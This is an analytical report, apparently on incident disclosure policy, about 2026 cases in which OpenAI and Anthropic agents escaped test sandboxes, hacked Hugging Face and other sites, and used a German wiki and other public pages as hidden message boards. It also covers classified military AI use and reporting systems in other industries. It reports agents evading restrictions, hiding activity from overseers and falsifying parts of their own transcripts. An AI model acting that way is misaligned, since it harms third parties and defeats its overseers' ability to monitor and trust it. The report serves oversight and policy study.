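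Anthropic's review is good evidence for the value of sharing serious incidents, but weaker evidence for sharing precursors. OpenAI had announced a break-in at a well-known company, which was hard for any competitor to ignore. A note in May saying that some agents had left each other messages and reached the internet might have gone unread, or it might have prompted a search of 141,006 runs.

### Testers who work for several companies

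OpenAI had a similar problem with the same testing company, Irregular. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had reached the live internet during a test there. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that a configuration error was to blame, and that the model broke into a real website and used credentials it found there to operate the site. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the internet access was deliberate, but that the testers and developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards and had different ideas of how the tests would run.

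Irregular could in principle have compared the two cases before either client knew of the other's. But it would first have had to notice them, and Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection until the review in July. A tester in this position is well placed to combine its clients' information, but it may owe each client confidentiality, and its contracts could forbid sharing. No published account says that contracts forbade it here.

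A shared tester also makes it harder to count incidents as independent evidence. If two developers report similar break-ins that both came from one badly configured environment, the reports are closer to one piece of evidence about the models than to two. This is the same problem of correlated errors as in the example of the ten labs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several developers, also reported its findings on August 4. Axios counts 19 actions in which OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to hack third parties during the institute's tests. Anthropic says the institute intentionally gave the Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, access to the internet. The institute's cases therefore show models attacking systems outside the exercise, but not escaping. Because the institute tests both companies' models, it could see that the behavior occurred in both,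 which neither company could have learned from its own logs.

These disclosures came within two weeks of OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI meanwhile widened its own review and found more cases in which agents had got past their limits. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, citing Reuters, quotes a source who called these cases limited and said that none of the agents involved were thought to have left OpenAI's network. Several organizations had begun searching at the same time, and some of what they found was months old, so the cluster of announcements in late July and August is weak evidence that models were misbehaving more often that summer.

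### Messages on a German wiki

During the same period, another set of messages was publicly visible on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the agents' first successful post to May 24. The programmer Simon Willison, summarizing the researchers' report, notes that agents had tested another wiki as early as May 11. Over about a month, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, sharing answers to timed research questions and ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

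A moderator of the wiki noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, and the agents responded by making backups. On June 21, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco looked at the site, and the editing stopped the next day. The outside researchers who uncovered the activity, led by the Nightingale Collective, concluded that OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down.

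If they are right, at least one person at OpenAI knew by June 21 that agents were using an outside website as a message board. Six days later, on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, and two weeks after June 21, the leaders of the July response did not learn of the board on their own server. Network addresses cannot show who was looking at the wiki or what they made of it, but OpenAI's later explanation is consistent with information being siloed. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, its term for models failing to follow human intentions, largely as a research question to be written up in research publications. It handled the break-in at Hugging Face through its security incident process. A researcher who saw the wiki and a security engineer who saw the compromised server could each have followed the usual procedure without learning what the other had seen.

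Deliberate silence played a larger part in what came next. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 4) reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into the broader pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation. If the four people are right, this incident comes closer than any other that year to showing secrecy slowing an inquiry. Even then, the secrecy can't have delayed the discovery of the Hugging Face break-in, which had already happened, unless the same attitude existed in June.

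OpenAI defends treating the wiki differently on the grounds that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did far less damage. Much of it was closer to spam than to hacking, although one outside expert called the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. But low harm is a weak reason for silence if the aim is to catch problems early, because precursors usually do little harm. Whether this was a precursor depends again on how the fault is defined. The wiki had no part in the route that agents took to Hugging Face. But OpenAI traced the agents' use of improvised message boards to habits they had picked up in training, and if those habits are the fault, the agents' use of the wiki and the internal board both seem to result from it.

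OpenAI had come close to describing the behavior in August. Its technical report uses a made-up example of agents passing each other answers to test questions inside web addresses to illustrate what the company had seen in training, but does not mention DseWiki or any other public site. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that the company refused to answer. The secret was a shallow one for these members, who had guessed that there might be more to learn, but the owners of other affected websites had no such suspicion.

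After the researchers published, other people quickly found more sites. Six investigators and groups identified more than ten within five days, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, whose reporters spoke to them or reviewed their work. One counted 18 and another 23. Many of the investigators simply searched the web for text or usernames that also appeared on the German wiki. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new sites on September 10.

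This second round of look-back reviews supports the first, and is in one respect more striking because the volunteers had no access to OpenAI's logs. The pages had been open to anyone for months, and a description of the behavior was enough to find them. OpenAI could have used its own records of where its agents had posted to find the pages and warn the owners. The man who hosts six of the affected wikis said that the company had not contacted him. OpenAI said in early September that it was still notifying people whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

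### How long the public waited

Before an organization discloses an incident, it has to recognize what happened and then decide to tell people. The table separates these two delays where the dates allow. "Staff noticed" means that someone at the developer had seen the activity, though they may not have understood it.

| Incident | Began | Staff noticed | Made public | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
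| Message board inside OpenAI | May 12 | Around May 26 | Early August, by OpenAI | About 12 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's role |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April | July 23 | July 30, by Anthropic | 13 to 17 weeks |
| German wiki | May 24 | Apparently June 21 | September 4, by outside researchers | About 15 weeks |
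| More than ten other websites | May | Unclear | September 9, by outside investigators | More than 14 weeks |

The Anthropic incidents and the wiki took similar lengths of time to become public, but most of the delay came at different stages. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its incidents and then published within a week. Someone at OpenAI apparently noticed the wiki after four weeks, but the public didn't hear about it for nearly 11 more, and then from someone else. A legal duty to report might have shortened the delay between noticing and disclosure, but not the delay before noticing, because a company can't report what it hasn't seen.

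The lag was shortest in the only incident where the victim noticed and spoke up. Hugging Face published before it knew whose agents had attacked it. If it had waited to find out, OpenAI would still have found the stolen credentials on July 20 and contacted it, so the two companies might have made the connection just as soon. But the public would have had to rely on them to agree to announce it.

The known incidents don't reliably show how often AI systems misbehave, because they come mainly from organizations that looked for misbehavior and published what they found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled before the summer, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about a new model, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more on condition of anonymity. Ranking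 developers by their number of known incidents would penalize the one that had published the most, and a developer that expects such a ranking has a reason to publish less.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents, such as how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI proposed one of the questions and set the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13. The agreement did not cover the security safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, or any wider pattern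 of similar incidents.

The original plan was a two-day visit, and the investigators began with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more and received about 200 others. During their second visit, they estimated that this set covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack; OpenAI calculated the share at roughly 30%. The company had earlier said assembling a fuller set would take substantial time, and the investigators had agreed to proceed without it as long as they could describe the gap. In mid-August, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and covered more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.

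The extra data changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as scheduled, they would have missed this and trusted the transcripts too much. There was also so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

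OpenAI could redact anything in the outside reviewers' report that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of the models' reasoning word for word, while their private report to the company had contained more than 100. The reviewers still praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and answering their questions, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". In a footnote, they acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

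Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Nolan quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who argues that groups like METR depend on companies for access and so have to keep their goodwill. The footnote lends his argument some support. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to a crash investigation in which the wreckage is gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. By contrast, the researchers who found the German wiki needed nobody's permission and could publish what they liked, but they saw only what the agents had left in public and had to infer from network addresses what OpenAI knew.

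The inquiry's seven questions were about the agents' conduct, not the staff's. It was not meant to establish who at OpenAI had known what, although the period it covered included the June 27 decision and the July 5 response. Public information about what the staff did comes from OpenAI's own account and from unnamed employees who spoke to reporters. Neither explains what the team that saw the board in May did next.

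## AI used or developed under government classification

Staff at OpenAI were free to tell each other about the message board, but on a classified network, a person who describes a model's failure to a colleague without clearance could face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. The law also bars volunteers from looking through classified logs, which rules out the kind of search that uncovered the agents' wikis. Within classified programs, however, a government can order its staff to record and report failures, and can give inspectors the clearances to check. How much classification delays recognition depends partly on whether those duties cover AI.

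### What a developer can see

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described it as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, the government declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuit made public some details of how the government uses Claude. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

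After Anthropic hands Claude over to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't see what people ask the model. A monitor in the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic also can't alter the model or shut it down, so to correct a fault it has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement without Anthropic's supervision. The company responds to the Pentagon's feedback, so it learns of a failure only if someone with access to the model chooses to report it.

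Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers on Claude's performance. This could mean that Claude worked well or that complaints never left the classified network. The one problem that the government's lawyers repeatedly raised came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic heard about this and worked with the government to fix it.

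Some people at Anthropic could legally receive a classified report. The company has a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, and its staff hold the clearances they need for classified work, according to a filing quoted by longform.social. But cleared staff could not repeat the details to uncleared colleagues, who might be training the replacement model. Someone in the government would first have to write a version those colleagues could read.

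In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025), Anthropic describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, gave it a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a nuclear weapon. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share with the company's technical staff, who used it to build a filter. Reports of AI failures in classified work could also be written in a form that can be shared. For example, "The model left out a dated warning when it summarized several documents" describes a failure without revealing a target or a source.

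The government has a good reason to shut the developer out. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with the fear that the company could disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. A sealed network prevents that, but it also keeps the people who know the model best from noticing when it misbehaves.

Asking questions can also be risky. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, whether Claude had been used in the operation. According to Scientific American, the question alarmed the Pentagon. The Pentagon was apparently referring to this exchange when it complained, in its memo on the supply chain risk, that Anthropic's leaders "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Anthropic denies that it was objecting to any operation, and the court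 found no evidence that it had tried to stop one.

The court ruled for Anthropic in August, but Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington later upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The use of Claude in a raid is a shallow secret, since its developer knows enough to ask about it. But a company may choose not to ask if it expects to lose contracts for doing so.

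### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016.

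An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The information was siloed within the classified world, although the missing fact was not secret. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Iranian business listings showed the school.

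The military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should attack a target and how. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but press accounts disagree about what Claude did. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes a more limited role, scanning and summarizing documents.

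Reporters also disagree about whether AI contributed to this strike. Albergotti's sources blame people who worked from outdated intelligence. They say the base had probably been on a target list for years, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, says the Pentagon's internal inquiry attributed the strike to old intelligence, late updates to satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

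None of these accounts describes an AI system acting outside its authorized limits. Software that repeats a false database entry is working as designed, and trusting it too much is its users' mistake. But each problem would need a different fix. If the database was wrong, the military can correct it without telling Anthropic. If Claude dropped a caveat from a summary, Anthropic would need to know, because the model could do the same for other users. The prompts and answers from that day might show which account is right, if the Pentagon kept them.

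More than three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

The military seems to have recognized its mistake quickly. An official quoted in an Associated Press investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the military had evidence almost at once that the school's site had been struck. In April, investigators gave their findings to US Central Command, which ran the operation. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

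Central Command acted on what it learned. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Secrecy therefore mainly delayed understanding outside the command, such as among the public and the developer. They can't judge whether more AI is a sensible fix because they don't know whether AI was part of the problem.

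Staffing is another possible explanation, and it has little to do with secrecy. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by 90%. These teams help compile the lists of schools, religious buildings and other sites that the military must not strike.

### Rules for recording and reporting failures

AI laws often exempt national security, so the duty to report a failure on a classified network has to come from the government's internal rules. Several American rules could apply to a case like Minab, though most cover weapons, civilian harm or unlawful spying rather than AI failures as such.

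| Rule | What it requires | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons (2023) | Testing and safeguards against weapons that engage the wrong target | Software that suggests targets but is not a weapon |
| Pentagon instruction on civilian harm (2023) | Commands assess and record reports of harm to civilians | Near misses |
| Pentagon directive on intelligence oversight (2017) | Staff report intelligence activities that may break the law or official policy | Failures in which nobody broke a rule |
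| National Security Act | Intelligence agencies tell committees of Congress about significant intelligence failures | Failures that nobody has recognized or thought significant |
| White House framework for AI in national security (2024) | Agencies test and monitor high-impact AI and list its uses every year | Uses for which an official has waived the requirements |

A disaster would probably trigger at least one of these rules, but an early sign of misbehavior could trigger none of them. For example, an analyst who notices that a model has invented a source and deletes the sentence has harmed no civilian and broken no law. None of the five rules entitles the developer to be told about the error. Practice may also have changed since officials wrote the rules. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed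 Realism".

Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This limits the worst abuses, but the records of a military strike usually contain real secrets along with the embarrassing material, so an official can keep the whole file closed for a legitimate reason.

### Arguments over developing AI in secret

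Governments could also classify the development of advanced AI. The best-known case for locking down the labs is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that AI as capable as human experts could arrive within a few years and would give a country a decisive military advantage. He thinks that AI companies could not stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights or the methods for training it. In his view, a theft would erase America's lead over China. It would also make AI development less safe, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when its models behave dangerously, while one in a close race may not dare to. He therefore wants isolated data centers, vetted staff and, eventually, a government project.

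Much of this could be true and still not justify secrecy about how models behave. News that agents have broken out of a test would not help a thief build a model, as weights and training methods would. That kind of news was enough to make Anthropic search its own records in July 2026. Aschenbrenner also assumes that the people in the lead will notice when they ought to slow down, which is harder if few people are allowed to look. His best answer would be that behavior and methods are not always easy to separate, since a full account of how a model learned to cheat might reveal how its developer trained it.

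Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build it may keep it secret while using it to speed up research. A small, isolated group would then have to judge whether the system was safe, without the many outside scientists who might spot an error. That group could also gain enormous power before anyone else could object.

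Kokotajlo once worried that openness would make rivals race harder, but came to think they would race as hard as they could anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy hides AI projects more from a country's own overseers than from its rivals.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because imperfect secrecy can still delay a rival. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States. Outside scientists may also be little help unless they can study the model itself, and giving many people that access increases the risk of theft. Volunteers found OpenAI's agents on more than ten websites, which supports Kokotajlo's belief that outsiders can help, but they succeeded because the agents had posted in public.

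*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, is about companies rather than governments. It warns that a company could use its most capable systems internally, especially to automate its own research, long before outsiders knew they existed. A system with hidden aims could then influence the design of its successors, and the company could accumulate power unobserved. The paper recommends internal oversight boards, limits on who may use such systems and for what, and disclosure of selected information to selected outsiders, including governments. A skeptic could object that the company would be choosing who receives that information.

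As Apollo's proposal shows, a government could keep weights and methods secret and still let outside experts with clearances examine how the models behave. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has worked in roughly this way for more than 30 years. Its cleared engineers inspect American nuclear weapons plants and publish safety recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly answer. Cleared reviewers would address much of Kokotajlo's objection about safety if they came from different backgrounds and did not depend on the project for their careers. They would do less to address his objection about power, because the government would decide who got a clearance.

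Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies, already have clearances and legal powers. An employee or contractor in the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to one, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. But someone must first recognize a serious problem, and an odd model output may not look like one.

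The watchdogs' independence also has limits. The Secretary of War can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating sensitive operations, but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others. The Pentagon inspector general's office published a report on Maven in 2022, but it was about how the Pentagon managed the contracts.

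On balance, there is a strong case for keeping weights and training methods secret, but a weak one for keeping findings about dangerous behavior secret. Nobody has tested either side's prediction about whether secrecy delays recognition of misbehavior, because no government is publicly known to have built a frontier model in secret and later declassified its records.

### Why the lack of published cases means little

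There is very little public evidence on classified AI. Most of it comes from court filings in one dispute, mostly anonymous officials' accounts of one strike, and outside studies of how strikes affected civilians. For example, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Such studies can compare casualties, but they can seldom show whether the software, the data or the people were at fault. None of this evidence documents a model acting outside its authorized limits on a classified network.

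Little can be concluded from the lack of published cases, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has seriously misbehaved on a classified network. If the public would hear about it only 5% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 49%. If the public would hear about it 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17%. Silence doesn't make misbehavior more likely in either case, so it is no reason to suspect a cover-up.

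## How reporting systems in other fields have performed

Aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and medicine all have systems for reporting problems before they become scandals or disasters. The crash of TWA 514 led to the aviation system, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to the nuclear one. Birth defects caused by thalidomide around 1960 led to international monitoring of medicines. These systems have run long enough to judge their results, and all of them miss a great deal.

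### Aviation reports that go to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can use it to report a near miss, a confusing chart or their own mistake. NASA runs the program, but the FAA pays for most of it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its role in punishing people who break aviation rules would discourage them from trusting the program.

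NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts read it within five working days. If they spot an urgent hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it. They combine reports about the same event into one record and may telephone a reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Selected reports go into a public database with all identifying details removed, and NASA destroys the originals.

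Destroying the names protects reporters even if someone later demands the files. But when a new hazard comes to light, researchers can review old reports in the database but can't ask the pilots who filed them what else happened.

Reporters also get a safe harbor, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used against them, within limits set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot who broke a rule by accident, provided the pilot reported it within 10 days and had no violations in the previous five years. It can still record the violation and act on violations it hears about from other sources. The promise does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA says NASA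 has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally gets more than 10,000, and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait, at the Gipper navigation beacon. The FAA found that a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the loop, and said it would have the charts corrected by October 5. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can't order these changes, so each one depends on the organization that receives the alert.

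The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous flying is. Reports to NASA's system fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had reduced flights (NASA, 2021). A rise could mean more danger, more traffic or more willingness to report. Monthly reports to a program run by ACSF, a charter aviation safety group, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists better safety, the end of winter weather and lower participation as possible reasons. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

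### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators then counted 15,214 encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 commercial flights. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

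According to FlightGlobal, the chair of the NTSB told reporters that the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time". In its final findings, summarized in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB found that the FAA had not analyzed the data adequately or acted in time, and had failed to act on recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators.

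The FAA had plenty of reports, and no secrecy rule kept it from reading them, but they were scattered. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that warning signs had built up in several databases without anyone raising the risk at a national level. It also heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. A promise of confidentiality at one agency may do little for an employee whose own manager doesn't want a report written.

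Local staff had already pointed out the conflict between helicopters and airliners, so the FAA had a reason to look for the pattern, though it was less obvious than it seems in hindsight. The 85 closest encounters amounted to about two a month, and an analyst would have seen their significance only after thinking to compare helicopters with airliners at that airport.

### Nuclear operators with a shared fate

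American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. When something goes wrong at one plant, the operator tells the institute, whose engineers pick out the important events and send the lessons to every other operator. With such a system, Three Mile Island's operators could have learned from the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

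INPO also inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include staff from other utilities, and grades it from 1 (the best) to 5. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, so a bad grade is embarrassing. It also means higher insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account.

Companies cooperate this way because an accident at one plant harms them all. A second Three Mile Island could have turned the public and the regulator against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance. When the utilities founded INPO, most had local monopolies, so an operator that admitted to a faulty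 pump did not lose customers to a neighbor. AI companies may share the fear of a disaster that discredits them all, but they compete for the same customers.

INPO keeps its grades and inspection reports from the public, though Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read the inspection reports. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group opposed to nuclear power, sued to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them because INPO did not normally release such material. INPO defends the secrecy on the grounds that plant staff speak more frankly in private. Critics reply that outsiders can't tell whether a plant is badly run or whether INPO is doing its job.

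Another incident at Davis-Besse, in 2002, supported the critics. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The commission had warned every plant about this kind of corrosion in 1988, but neither its inspections nor INPO's had made the operator act in time.

Faults nevertheless shut down American reactors much less often than they used to. A typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year in the early 1980s and less than once a year by the 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its rules over the same period, and utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops. Nobody can separate these causes with confidence, because every American operator belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison.

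### The federal exchange for cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, part of the US Cybersecurity Act of 2015, is meant to remove companies' legal reasons for keeping quiet about attacks. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists its main protections. A company that shares technical signs of an attack, such as an internet address that hackers are using, has limited liability for doing so and keeps its legal privilege. The public can't obtain the shared material through a freedom of information request.

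Companies can no longer count on this protection to last. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress restored it on November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. After further short extensions, it is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

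The act also required the Department of Homeland Security to build an exchange. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016. This free service passes signs of attacks and ways to block them between participants' computers. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general.

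| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes a 2024 report in which the inspector general investigated the decline. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the exchange without explanation. One major organization learned of the exchange only through its own research. But the number of items shared collapsed mainly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million of them, stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its information into the exchange.

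The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. One cybersecurity company, which joined that March, supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The total is therefore a poor measure of how widely organizations are sharing, and it could collapse again if that company left.

It also gives little information about quality. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. Only 10 answered, all private organizations, and they found the exchange useful. Satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, found that sharing improved overall in 2023 and 2024. But the Commerce Department said many items lacked the context needed to tell whether they still mattered, and one Treasury office said CISA's information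 arrived weeks or months after the attackers became active.

The joint report also contains unusually direct evidence that classification interfered with sharing, even when everyone involved wanted sharing to work. Treasury said that threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which greatly reduced its practical value, and that declassified versions often came without context. The Commerce and Justice departments could not transfer signs of attacks from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protecting. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that any successes did not justify the cost of the technology and labor. These are officials' own accounts, and the report gives no figure for how many attacks succeeded as a result.

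Some companies remain wary despite the legal protection. The Justice Department found that they feared trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement and worried about antitrust law, even though the act contains an antitrust exemption.

### Side effects that doctors don't report

After a medicine goes on sale, regulators depend heavily on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects, but most go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported.

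Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. Among 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an extreme example from Canada, where hospitals had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin dies and peels away, over six years. The national monitoring program received reports of 4% of them.

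*Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen's Neuropsychiatric Safety* lists the main reasons people don't report adverse drug reactions: lack of awareness, the difficulty of reporting, a belief that the reaction is minor, and fear of the consequences. These reasons have little to do with secrecy, and an engineer who sees an AI agent do something odd could stay silent for any of them.

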